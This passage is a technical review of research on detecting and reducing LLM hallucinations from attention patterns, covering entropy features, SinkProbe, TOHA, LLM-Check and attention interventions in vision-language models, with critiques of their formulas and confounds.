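*Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues, September 2026) compared hallucinated answers with other answers in four models. The questions came from TruthfulQA and NQ-Open, a collection of 3,610 real Google searches. GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference. When the researchers checked 100 prompts by hand, its labels were right for 87% to 92% of the answers, depending on the model.

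For each head, their detector gives a linear probe the joint entropy and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a measure they call outgoingness. They later added average self-attention, the attention tokens give themselves. The scores below are averages over both datasets and two sampling temperatures.

| Model | Entropy in hallucinated answers | Self-attention in hallucinated answers | AUROC with entropy | Gain from entropy | Further gain from self-attention |
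|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | Higher | Lower in most heads | 0.815 | 0.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Mistral 7B | Higher | Lower in most heads | 0.788 | 1.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Phi-4 | Little change | Higher in most heads | 0.831 | 1.5 points | 1.0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | Little change | Higher in most heads | 0.784 | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |

In LLaMA and Mistral, tokens in hallucinated answers spread their attention more widely. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, such tokens attended more to themselves, especially in later layers, while average entropy hardly changed. Across the 16 combinations of model, dataset and temperature, the four-number detector scored between 0.74 and 0.85. In 13 of them, it beat both a method that uses Laplacian eigenvalues of the attention matrix and a method that compares several sampled answers.

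Adding entropy to the outgoingness features improved all 16 scores, but only by 0.4 to 1.7 points, or 1.1 on average. Because entropy was the last of the four features added, these gains show what it contributes beyond outgoingness, not how well it works alone.

The average gain was largest in Phi-4, where average entropy barely changed, and smallest in LLaMA, where it changed most clearly. Entropy can rise in some of Phi-4's heads and fall in others, and the probe can use those changes even if they cancel out in the average. In LLaMA, outgoingness may already provide much of the same information as entropy.

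### What outgoingness and joint entropy measure

The printed definition of outgoingness starts with the total weight on the edges leaving token $u$, then adds the totals for the two tokens that an edge connects:

$$d(u) = \sum_v w_{uv}, \qquad \mathrm{Outgoingness}(u,v) = d(u) + d(v)$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the attention from $u$ to $v$, so $d(u)$ is a row sum and always equals one. Outgoingness would therefore be exactly 2 for every pair of tokens and could not distinguish any answers. The measure varies only if the sum leaves out each token's attention to itself. In that case,

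$$\mathrm{Outgoingness}(u,v) = 2 - A_{uu} - A_{vv}$$

This version matches the paper's statement that low outgoingness indicates self-focused attention, but not the statement that $d(u)$ measures how broadly a token attends. A token that puts 0.1 of its attention on itself and 0.9 on one other token has the same $d(u)$ as a token that puts 0.1 on itself and 0.1 on each of nine others, although their entropies are 0.33 and 2.30 nats.

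If the released features do follow this formula, then higher outgoingness and lower self-attention in LLaMA are the same finding reported twice. (If the code instead sums over attending tokens, outgoingness is built from column sums and measures something else entirely.)

Joint entropy has a problem with length. Jalilifard and colleagues divide every weight by the total weight in the matrix, which is $n$ when the rows sum to one. This makes every attending token equally likely, with probability $1/n$, so

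$$H(U,V) = H(U) + H(V \mid U) = \log n + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} H_i$$

For the four-token example, the joint entropy is $2 + 1.06 = 3.06$ bits, and nearly two thirds of it comes from the length. Doubling the length of a text adds 1 bit (0.69 nats) to the joint entropy even if the mean row entropy stays the same. The values of Jalilifard and colleagues' features depend on response length, although they call the features independent of it. Only the number of features stays the same at every length.

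Length could therefore explain some of the higher entropy in LLaMA and Mistral, if their hallucinated answers were longer than the correct ones. They plausibly were, because each added detail is another chance for an error. The paper doesn't compare answers of similar length.

Another of its results fits this explanation. The researchers also measured Forman–Ricci curvature, which is lower when a graph has more severe bottlenecks. They substitute entropy for part of it because entropy takes less compute, and they reason that broader attention reduces the curvature's penalty term. Hallucinated answers in LLaMA had lower curvature but higher entropy, although by this reasoning the two should move in the same direction. Longer texts could produce this combination, since the penalty adds a term for every neighboring token and joint entropy also grows with length.

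### Answers that come with a source passage

In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) found a much stronger link on one dataset, HaluEval-QA, which gives a passage, a correct answer and a hallucinated answer for each question. The model reads a supplied answer instead of writing its own. Aiersilan computed the entropy of the last answer token's attention row, averaged over heads, in the first, middle and last layers, and treated higher entropy as a sign of hallucination.

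| Dataset | Source passage supplied | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | Yes | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 |
| TruthfulQA | No | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 |
| FEVER | No | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 |
| Simple true and false statements | No | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 |

Each score comes from the best of the three layers. For Qwen on TruthfulQA, even that score is below 0.5, so any effect there is slight and in the opposite direction.

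Aiersilan proposes that attention concentrates on the relevant part of the passage when the passage supports the answer. This is less likely given that all three HaluEval-QA scores come from the first layer. Each token's query and key in that layer depend only on its own embedding and position, because no earlier attention step has combined information across tokens. A head there can match the answer's last word to the same word in the passage, but it can't check whether the passage supports the whole statement.

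The same result could appear if hallucinated answers in the dataset are longer or more often end in a full stop, since the last token's entropy would then differ for reasons unrelated to truth. Testing the same answers with matched lengths and endings would distinguish these explanations. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors did better on every dataset, with scores of at least 0.90.

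### Why neither direction is a general rule

The untrained version of Head Entropy and the study by Jalilifard and colleagues have two models in common, but their results on direction are almost opposite.

| Model | Untrained average of the trace, AUROC | Average entropy in hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 (close to chance) | Clearly higher |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 (higher when wrong) | Little change |

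The studies differ in their questions, their labels and what they measure. The trace, like Rényi entropy, hardly responds to small weights. If a token gives 0.9 of its attention to BOS, spreading the other 0.1 over 100 tokens instead of one raises the trace only from 0.18 to 0.19, while Shannon entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.79 nats. In heads with a strong sink, the trace therefore mostly reflects how much attention BOS receives, while Shannon entropy also responds to how the rest is spread, so wrong answers could change one measure without changing the other.

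Even if everyone measured entropy the same way, the same value could mean different things. Suppose a passage contains three dates and a question asks when a bridge opened. A head has zero entropy whether it attends only to the right date, only to a wrong date or only to BOS. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) gives a similar example, in which tokens that attend strongly to a doubtful number may themselves be part of the hallucination. Broad attention is also ambiguous, because a head may be combining several relevant passages or may have found nothing relevant.

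The sign can also differ between heads in one model. One head might give BOS 99% of its attention until it finds a relevant token, then split its attention equally between BOS and that token, which raises its entropy from 0.06 to 0.69 nats. Another head might spread its attention evenly over ten tokens until it finds a relevant one, then give that token all its attention, which lowers its entropy from 2.30 nats to zero. If finding the relevant token usually leads to a right answer, a probe needs opposite signs for these two heads, and averaging their entropies would hide part of the signal. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* (2025) reports a similar inconsistency across layers in image models.

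Comparing models instead of answers gives only weak support for the idea that high entropy means hallucination. *$S^3$* (2026) tested variants of Qwen3-30B-A3B on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and measured the hallucination rate, the share of attempted answers that didn't match the reference. The rate was 78.7% for the variant with the lowest attention entropy, 80.4% for the original model, and 81.3% for the variant with the highest entropy. This order matches the prediction, but there are only three models and their rates span just 2.6 points. The models also declined to answer different numbers of questions, from 116 for the original to 675 for the high-entropy variant, so the rates don't cover the same questions.

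## Do wrong answers show in which tokens receive attention?

The attention that tokens receive also helps predict whether an answer is correct. SinkProbe, a detector that uses sink scores, reaches an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.90 when its training and test questions come from the same set. It scores only about one point higher than the closest attention-based methods, and its results don't show that wrong answers have stronger sinks. The question itself and the length of the text may explain part of its success.

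### How SinkProbe works

Binkowski and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, and the researchers save the attention matrix of every head.
2. In each head, they compute every token's sink score, averaged over the queries that can attend to that token.
3. They sort the scores and keep the $k$ largest.
4. They join the scores from all heads into one list, and a logistic regression turns it into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

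The four-token head used earlier to compare measures had sink scores of 0.45, 0.20, 0.70 and 0.20. With $k = 2$, the method keeps 0.70 and 0.45. Sorting discards the tokens' positions, so the regression's inputs do not directly show whether 0.70 belongs to BOS, a comma or a name.

The researchers tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven question sets, five with factual or reading questions and two with mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 labelled the answers by comparing them with reference answers, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the results. Hallucinations made up between 12% and 82% of the answers, depending on the model and the questions. For each combination of model and question set, the researchers split the answers into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part.

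SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, but its median gain over the best competitor was only 1.1%, and just two gains exceeded 2%. Its five losses averaged 3.4%. On TruthfulQA with Mistral-Nemo, SinkProbe scored 0.821 and the runner-up 0.811, with standard deviations of 0.052 and 0.030 across the five parts. Each part contained only about 40 correct answers, so large variation is expected.

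Winning 23 of 28 comparisons still makes a small real advantage likely, although the comparisons share questions and so aren't independent. All methods used the same five parts, so reporting the difference within each part would give a more precise test.

### How many sinks matter

Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of $k$ from 1 to 100 and reported the best one for each of 28 combinations. It was 25 or higher in 25 of them. But much smaller values did nearly as well, and performance rose most steeply between $k = 2$ and $k = 5$. Most of the useful information is therefore in each head's few largest scores.

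SinkProbe's reported score for each combination is the best result from nine values of $k$. The trained versions of Lookback Lens and TOHA, two competing methods described below, have no such setting. Because the margins are about 1%, choosing the best $k$ could account for some of SinkProbe's wins.

To find out which scores matter, the researchers trained another probe with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. About 1% to 4% of the coefficients remained. For example, the probe kept 38 of 6,720 for Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and 510 of 12,800 for Mistral-Nemo on NQ-Open. The middle and last layers contributed most.

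These counts may make the signal look more localised than it is. When several heads carry the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others. SHAP, another way of measuring importance, spread importance over more scores. The counts also seem to depend on the number of answers, since both models kept the fewest coefficients on the two smallest question sets.

The coefficients can be positive or negative, and the paper doesn't report which sign is more common. Binkowski and colleagues hypothesise that hallucinations accompany a shift from broad attention over the input to attention concentrated on a few tokens. Their results are consistent with that hypothesis, but also with many heads having weaker sinks when the answer is wrong.

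### Sinks in the generated answer

The highest-scoring token was almost always in the prompt and was often BOS. From the third rank on, high-scoring tokens increasingly came from the generated answer, especially on GSM8K. The most frequent ones were special tokens, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers.

Some of these later sinks may come from how SinkProbe averages attention. No other token can attend to the last token, so its score is its self-attention. In an identity head, where each token attends only to itself, every column sum is 1. But with 100 tokens, the last token scores 1, the one before it 1/2, and the one before that 1/3, while the first scores 0.01. The highest scores therefore belong to tokens at the end of the answer, even though no other token attends to them. Requiring a minimum number of queries would exclude them.

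### Sinks with large value vectors

Ordinary sinks have short value vectors, but Binkowski and colleagues argue that their probe relies mostly on computationally active sinks, which have long ones.

The evidence comes from Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K and NQ-Open. At the tokens that the probe treats as important, the researchers measured the length of the attention output,

$$O_u = \sum_{i \le u} A_{ui} V_i$$

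They then compared its average in hallucinated and correct answers, layer by layer. In the middle layers, the difference was largest where the probe's coefficients were largest. In some other layers, the difference and the coefficients did not follow the same pattern.

This measurement doesn't isolate the sink's value vector, because the length of the output also depends on how widely the token attends. If a token attends evenly to 16 independent value vectors of equal length, its output is about a quarter as long as if it attended to just one. Narrower attention could therefore lengthen the outputs in hallucinated answers without any change in the value vectors. Comparing the sinks' value norms directly would separate the two explanations.

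Binkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern is only a correlation and that testing its cause would require changing the sinks. In their lay summary for the conference, they go further and write that attention gets trapped on specific words right before a model hallucinates. But SinkProbe averages attention over the finished text, so it can't show whether the change comes before or after the false statement.

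### Laplacian eigenvalues and sink scores

SinkProbe has an exact mathematical link to an earlier detector, which Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, based on the attention matrix's Laplacian. A Laplacian describes the connections in a graph. Here the tokens are the points of the graph, the attention weights are its connections, and

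$$L = D - A$$

The matrix $D$ is zero except on its diagonal, where entry $i$ is the average attention that token $i$ receives from the queries that can attend to it. This is the sink score $s_i$. Under a causal mask, $A$ is lower triangular, so $L$ is too. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

$$\det(L - \lambda I) = \prod_i (s_i - A_{ii} - \lambda)$$

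The eigenvalues are the values of $\lambda$ that make this product zero:

$$\lambda_i = s_i - A_{ii}$$

Each eigenvalue is therefore a token's sink score minus its attention to itself. The researchers also tested the eigenvalues of the attention matrix, which are the weights each token gives itself, $A_{ii}$.

Subtracting self-attention can change which tokens rank highest. The table shows this for the same four-token head.

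| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Sink score | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Self-attention | 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Laplacian eigenvalue | −0.55 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0 |

The fourth token has the largest eigenvalue although it receives the least attention. The last eigenvalue is always zero because the last token's sink score equals its self-attention. The first token attends only to itself, so its eigenvalue is its sink score minus one. Even a BOS token with a sink score of 0.9 has an eigenvalue of −0.1, which can rank below those of tokens that receive almost no attention.

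Keeping only the largest eigenvalues can therefore leave out the strongest sink. This may be why SinkProbe did better than the Laplacian eigenvalues in 26 of the 28 combinations, despite the exact link between them.

### LLM-Check and self-attention

Binkowski and colleagues argue that three other detectors also depend on sinks, but these links are only suggestive. LLM-Check (2024) uses the logarithm of each token's self-attention, averaged over the $H$ heads in a layer and the $T$ tokens in the text:

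$$\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log A_{ii}^{(h)}$$

The method treats a low score as a sign of hallucination and requires no training. A strong sink lowers the score because it leaves less attention for the diagonal, but attention to any other token does the same. A token that puts 10% of its attention on itself contributes $\log 0.1 = -2.30$ whether the other 90% goes to BOS or to the previous word.

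The score also falls as the text gets longer. Under perfectly even attention, it is −3.64 for 100 tokens and −4.32 for 200. If wrong answers tend to be longer, LLM-Check could detect some of them from length alone.

LLM-Check scored between 0.64 and 0.77 in the SinkProbe experiments. It scored lower in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues, 2025), between 0.44 and 0.61 for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. LLM-Check's fixed direction may be one weakness, since Jalilifard and colleagues found higher self-attention in hallucinated answers from Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B.

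### Lookback Lens and attention to the prompt

Lookback Lens compares a generated token's attention to the prompt with its attention to the answer so far. In Binkowski and colleagues' notation, the ratio for token $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LR}_i = \frac{\bar a_{\text{answer}}}{\bar a_{\text{prompt}} + \bar a_{\text{answer}}}$$

Here $\bar a_{\text{prompt}}$ and $\bar a_{\text{answer}}$ are the average attention weights per prompt token and per answer token. A high ratio means that the model attends more to the tokens it has already generated, which Lookback Lens treats as a sign that the answer may be wrong.

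Because the formula uses averages instead of totals, the ratio can be high even when most attention goes to the prompt. Suppose 100 prompt tokens receive 0.8 of the attention and 10 answer tokens receive 0.2. The averages per token are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.71.

Attention to BOS also counts as attention to the prompt. A head that gives 0.8 of its attention to BOS has the same ratio as one that gives 0.8 to the relevant passage, even though it may not be using the passage at all. Binkowski and colleagues state that the ratio and sink scores have no algebraic relation. They are connected only because each row sums to one, so a token that attends more to a sink must attend less to everything else.

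### TOHA and distances between tokens

Bazarova and colleagues designed TOHA for answers that should follow a supplied text. It measures how closely an attention head connects the answer to the prompt.

The method defines the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention between them, so strong attention means a short distance. It treats all prompt tokens as already connected to one another, then links every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens, using the smallest possible total distance. These links form a minimum spanning forest. The head's score is the total distance divided by the number of answer tokens, and a high score suggests a hallucination.

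For example, suppose the first answer token gives 0.1 of its attention to a single prompt token, and the second gives 0.5 to the same prompt token and 0.4 to the first answer token. The three distances are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.6. The shortest solution connects the second answer token to the prompt and the first answer token to the second, for a total of $0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1$, or 0.55 per answer token.

The researchers choose heads by comparing each head's average scores for hallucinated and correct answers in a labelled set of 100. They then average the scores of the heads with the largest differences, using at most ten. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B separated the two groups on all three datasets compared. The AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 for Mistral-7B and from 0.56 to 0.90 for Llama-2-7B, and was lowest on news summaries for both models.

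An attention sink can make an answer look well connected to the prompt even if the answer doesn't use the source text. If every answer token puts 0.9 of its attention on BOS, each can connect to the prompt at a distance of 0.1, so the head's score is at most 0.1.

In the heads TOHA selects, hallucinated answers have longer distances, so their strongest connections, including those to BOS, tend to be weaker. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that hallucination always means more attention to a prompt sink, although different heads could change in opposite directions.

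### Comparing the detectors

The methods have similar average scores across all 28 combinations in the SinkProbe experiments. All except the first entry use a trained logistic regression.

| Method | What it measures | Link to column sums | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Check, untrained | Average log self-attention over all heads | Suggestive | 0.70 |
| LLM-Check, trained | Average log self-attention in each head | Suggestive | 0.79 |
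| Attention eigenvalues | Largest self-attention weights | Suggestive | 0.79 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | Largest values of sink score minus self-attention | Exact | 0.80 |
| Lookback Lens | Attention to the answer relative to the prompt | Suggestive | 0.81 |
| TOHA distance, trained | Distance from answer to prompt | Suggestive | 0.81 |
| SinkProbe | Largest sink scores | Direct | 0.82 |

Training made the biggest difference. LLM-Check gained nine points when a regression weighted each head separately, while the methods in the last four rows scored within two points of one another.

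Sink scores lack some of the information in the other measures. The trained version of LLM-Check uses only the diagonal, yet on UMWP, a collection of mathematical word problems, it scored 0.809 for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 0.757 for SinkProbe.

### Marking the hallucinated words

SinkProbe gives one score for a whole answer. Ogasa and Arase instead try to mark the hallucinated words, using three features for each token in each head:

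- the average attention it receives, corrected for position
- its incoming entropy, which is meant to measure how evenly that attention is spread over the attending tokens
- its outgoing entropy, which is the normalised row entropy

Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gets 3,072 numbers, three per head. A small transformer receives these numbers for every token in the answer and labels each token as hallucinated or not. Its final layer takes neighbouring labels into account, which helps because hallucinations often span several words.

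The researchers use the part of the attention matrix that covers the answer, which excludes BOS and the source text. These features therefore measure how the answer's tokens attend to one another, and a BOS sink can affect the features only indirectly.

They trained and tested the detector on RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which hallucinations are labelled. It covers question answering, descriptions of structured data and news summaries. The table compares the detector's F1 scores with those of a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to find the hallucinated spans. The first column gives the F1 score for marking every token as hallucinated.

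| Task | Mark everything | Incoming attention alone | All three features | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 10 | 54.6 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Structured data | 8 | 54.2 | 55.3 | 50.4 |
| Summaries | 6 | 40.5 | 42.7 | 41.6 |

Incoming attention alone provides most of the performance, and the two entropies add between 1.1 and 2.2 points. The researchers added both entropies at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. The gain on question answering is also uncertain because the paper's figures for incoming attention alone are inconsistent. Its precision of 46.8 and recall of 54.7 would give an F1 score of 50.4, but the paper prints 54.6.

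These figures come from the first version of the paper, where the formula for incoming entropy has the normalisation error described earlier, so they may not show how useful the intended feature is. The version published in November 2025, *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, reports the same overall result, that the method beats strong baselines on tasks with longer inputs, such as structured data and summaries.

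On question answering, the attention-based detector found more of the hallucinated tokens than the fine-tuned model did (69% compared with 57%) but also raised more false alarms. Ogasa and Arase suggest that one reason may be the shorter source texts, which averaged 400 tokens, compared with more than 700 in the other tasks.

The detector's advantage on the longer tasks depends on which model supplies the attention weights. With Qwen2.5-7B, the detector beat the fine-tuned model by only 0.3 points on structured data and 1.1 on summaries, and it lost by 8.0 on question answering.

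Detection also depends on the type of error. On question answering, the detector found 74% of tokens in clearly unsupported additions but only 4% of tokens in clear contradictions of the source. On structured data, it found 51% of tokens in such additions and 65% in such contradictions. Contradictions evidently produce different attention patterns in different tasks.

Lookback Lens scored at most 20.5 in this comparison and close to zero on the two longer tasks, because it labelled almost every token as correct. Hallucinated tokens make up only 3% to 5% of the test answers, so a lower threshold for marking them might have helped. The SinkProbe experiments used AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and this may partly explain why Lookback Lens did much better there.

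### Labels from a language model

The labels limit how precisely researchers can compare detectors. GPT-4 mislabelled roughly a tenth of the answers that Jalilifard and colleagues checked by hand. If a test set has equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the judge mislabels 10% of each, even a perfect detector would score only 0.90. All the methods share the same labels, so their ranking may still be correct, but differences of about 1% are much smaller than the likely error in the labels.

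Binkowski and colleagues checked a random subset of GPT-4.1's decisions by hand but don't report how many were wrong. They also removed answers that were too long or that the judge couldn't verify. For Llama-3.1-8B on HaluEval-QA, this excluded 2,468 of 10,000 answers. The scores therefore cover only answers that were relatively easy to label, and performance on the excluded answers could differ.

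### Text length as a rival explanation

SinkProbe uses a fixed number of scores, but their values depend on the length of the text. With perfectly even attention, the fiftieth-largest sink score is 0.014 on 100 tokens and 0.009 on 200 tokens. A regression that receives 50 or 100 scores per head could therefore estimate the length of the text quite well.

TOHA divides by the number of answer tokens, which removes the most obvious effect of length. A longer answer can still change the average, because later tokens can attend to more of the answer and may give the prompt less attention.

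Length alone had some predictive value in van Dijk's tests, described earlier. Neither the SinkProbe comparison nor the main TOHA comparison includes a detector that uses only length, so it's unclear how much of either method's performance depends on length. Testing right and wrong answers of similar length would help settle this.

### Recognising the question instead of the error

A detector can also score well by recognising questions that a model usually gets wrong. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) argues that published results partly reflect such shortcuts, which don't carry over to new kinds of question.

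UMWP may offer such a shortcut, since some of its problems can't be solved with the information given. SinkProbe had both its largest gain and its largest loss on this dataset.

SinkProbe computes its scores over the whole text, and its highest-ranking token is nearly always in the prompt, so it can use information about the question. One way to remove this shortcut is to sample several answers to each question and compare right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

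Detectors can also be tested on a different question set from the one used for training. The main SinkProbe results come from training and testing on the same set, so they don't show how well the probe transfers. Head Entropy, the trained detector based on row entropy, lost most of its advantage over an untrained average when tested on different questions. Bazarova and colleagues tested TOHA's transfer on Mistral-7B. Its performance changed by no more than its usual variation on the two summary datasets and remained competitive on the others. TOHA chooses at most ten heads, so it has less opportunity to learn the features of one question set than a detector that fits thousands of coefficients.

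### Different kinds of hallucination

The most useful detector may depend on the kind of error. In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested six models separately on extrinsic hallucinations, which are claims that the model's training data doesn't support, and intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict or go beyond the supplied text.

Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, was effective at detecting extrinsic hallucinations. It generally failed on intrinsic ones, where a method that includes attention to the input did better. A model can misread a passage the same way every time, so its sampled answers may agree even though they are all wrong.

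The role of attention in this result is uncertain. The method of Hajji and colleagues updates the model's confidence $c_t$ at each new token:

$$c_t = \alpha\, p_t + (1-\alpha)\, a_t\, c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model gave the token, $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms, and $a_t$ is the token's average attention to the input tokens. Each row of attention weights sums to one, so with a 500-token input, $a_t$ can't exceed 0.002. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and $p_t = 0.6$, the first term is 0.3 and the second is at most 0.001. Unless the code rescales the attention, the result depends almost entirely on the token probabilities.

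Another version averages attention over all earlier tokens. Apart from a token's attention to itself, this average is one divided by the number of tokens, so it mostly measures length.

Mixing the two kinds of error in one test can hide such differences. SinkProbe's seven question sets include questions that models answer from memory and questions about a supplied passage, but all use the same kind of label. A single AUROC doesn't show which kind of error the probe detects.

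### Small models

The SinkProbe and TOHA experiments cover models with at most 13 billion parameters. The best open-weight models are now far larger, and some have architectures that weaken or remove the first-token sink. A probe would have to be retrained for each model, because each of its coefficients applies to a particular attention head. It is also uncertain whether the same features would remain informative in these models.

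## Does changing attention change how often models hallucinate?

Detectors only show that attention patterns correlate with errors. Binkowski and colleagues, for example, can predict wrong answers from sink scores but don't know whether sinks cause the errors. To test for causes, other researchers have changed how models attend and measured whether they make fewer errors. Most of these experiments use vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Several of the changes make the models mention fewer objects that aren't in the image, but none of the experiments shows that changing row entropy or column sums alone reduces factual errors.

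### How an image enters the attention matrix

A vision encoder turns an image into a set of vectors, usually one for each small patch. Another network converts these into vectors that the language model can process, and they join the text in a single sequence. LLaVA-1.5, which appears in most of these studies, uses 576 image tokens. Each token has its own row and column in the attention matrix.

For each new word of a caption, the model divides its attention among the system prompt, the image, the user's question and the words written so far.

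### How researchers count invented objects

*See Only When Needed* (Lei, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) explains that CHAIR and POPE are two common measures of object hallucination. CHAIR checks the objects named in a caption against a list of what the image contains. CHAIR$_S$ is the share of captions with at least one invented object, and CHAIR$_I$ is the share of all object mentions that are invented. If ten captions name four objects each, and three captions each include one invented object, CHAIR$_S$ is 30% and CHAIR$_I$ is 7.5%. A model can lower both scores by describing less, so it's important to check caption length and recall (the share of real objects that the captions mention).

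POPE asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a dog in the image. Some questions name absent objects, which may be chosen at random, common across the image collection, or likely to appear with the objects in the picture. Questions about the last kind are the hardest. Neither measure covers other factual errors, such as a wrong date.

### OPERA's column penalty

*OPERA* (2023), an early intervention, was based on the observation that models often invent objects after a "summary token". This is a generated token, often a punctuation mark, that later tokens attend to heavily while attending too little to the image. For example, after mentioning a road, the model may add cars that aren't there.

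To detect this pattern, the method multiplies the attention weights in each column within a window of recently generated tokens and takes the largest product:

$$\varphi = \max_j \prod_i \sigma A_{ij}$$

The factor $\sigma$ scales up the weights so that their product doesn't become extremely small. With $\sigma = 50$, a column with four weights of 0.1 has a product of 625. A column with weights of 0.37, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has the same sum but a product of 2.3. The measure is high when many later tokens attend to the same token, while a column sum can be high because of a single later token.

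The model generates text with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most promising ones. *OPERA* lowers a candidate's score when $\varphi$ is high. If the pattern persists, the method goes back to the summary token and chooses a different next word. Adding this step to the penalty lowered CHAIR$_S$ by a further 0.6 to 5.6 points in tests on four models.

*MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the method with later ones on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table gives the combined score on four of the fourteen subtasks in MME, a broad set of yes-or-no questions about images. These four cover the existence, number, position and colour of objects, and the maximum combined score is 800. HEAL is Qin and colleagues' method.

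| Method | CHAIR$_S$ (%) | CHAIR$_I$ (%) | Recall (%) | Caption length | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beam search | 51.0 | 15.2 | 75.2 | 102.2 | 565 |
| *OPERA* | 47.0 | 14.6 | 78.5 | 95.3 | 549 |
| VAR | 52.4 | 14.5 | 79.1 | 103.0 | 631 |
| EAH | 36.4 | 9.9 | 74.9 | 97.7 | 604 |
| HEAL | 36.7 | 10.7 | 79.1 | 99.8 | 670 |

The column penalty lowered CHAIR$_S$ by 4 points. Captions became shorter but mentioned more of the real objects, so the improvement probably doesn't come from leaving objects out. The MME score fell by 16 points, mainly because the colour score dropped from 151 to 123.

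This is weak evidence that heavy columns cause hallucinations, because the method changes which words are chosen and never edits the attention weights themselves. Different words come with different attention patterns, so the penalty could work by steering the model away from certain kinds of sentence.

### Changing how much attention tokens receive

SPAR edits columns directly. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, argue that text tokens attend to some parts of an image whatever the text says, and that this drowns out useful information. In the first two layers, SPAR computes the average attention that each image token $j$ receives from the text tokens $T$, then subtracts a multiple of it from every weight in the column:

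$$A'_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; A_{ij} - \lambda(1+\beta S_j)\,\bar A_j\bigr), \qquad \bar A_j = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T} A_{ij}$$

The average $\bar A_j$ is a sink score that counts only attention from text. The number $S_j$ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher for image tokens whose vectors have unusually high variance. Both $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 1, so the method subtracts between one and two times the average.

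For example, suppose three text tokens each give a patch of sky 0.2 of their attention, and only the third attends to a patch showing a dog, with weight 0.3. If $S_j$ is 0.5 for both patches, SPAR subtracts 0.3 from each of the sky patch's weights and 0.15 from each of the dog patch's. This leaves no attention on the sky patch and 0.15 on the dog patch, from the third token.

SPAR then returns part of the removed attention to the surviving image tokens. It returns more when one of them clearly dominates, but never more than it removed. The image's total share of attention therefore can't rise under the printed formulas, so any benefit must come from changing which parts of the image receive attention.

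On LLaVA-1.5, SPAR cut the share of captions with an invented object by 6 points, to 49.0%, and the share of invented mentions by 2.3 points, to 14.0%. The main results on CHAIR, the caption test, include neither recall nor caption length. On POPE, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 85.2%. The model gave fewer false "yes" answers but missed more real objects, with recall falling from 90.4% to 85.7%. The time per answer rose from 0.41 to 0.42 seconds in one test. Accuracy on three general benchmarks changed by between −1.1 and +0.1 points.

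Another test suggests that subtracting the column average alone does little. GaslightingBench follows a model's answer with a message that wrongly denies it. After this message, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 24.7%, rising to 33.9% with a prompt designed to resist such pressure. Accuracy was 41.7% with full SPAR and 35.2% with SPAR minus the adjustment for $S_j$. In one ablation, SPAR without column subtraction scored exactly the same as the protective prompt, so the SPAR tests apparently used that prompt too. If so, subtracting the plain average and redistributing the attention added only 1.3 points.

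Strengthening image sinks can also reduce invented objects. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes EAH as spreading visual sinks in early layers. EAH had the lowest CHAIR scores in Qin and colleagues' comparison. Large columns on image tokens are therefore unlikely to be harmful in general.

Results for the same method also vary between papers. VAR moves attention from image sinks to other parts of the image. Its CHAIR$_S$ was slightly worse than the baseline's in Qin and colleagues' comparison (52.4% against 51.0%) but much better in Jiao and colleagues' (43.2% against 55.0%). The two baselines used different decoding methods, and results that vary this much make rankings across papers unreliable.

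### Editing sink keys

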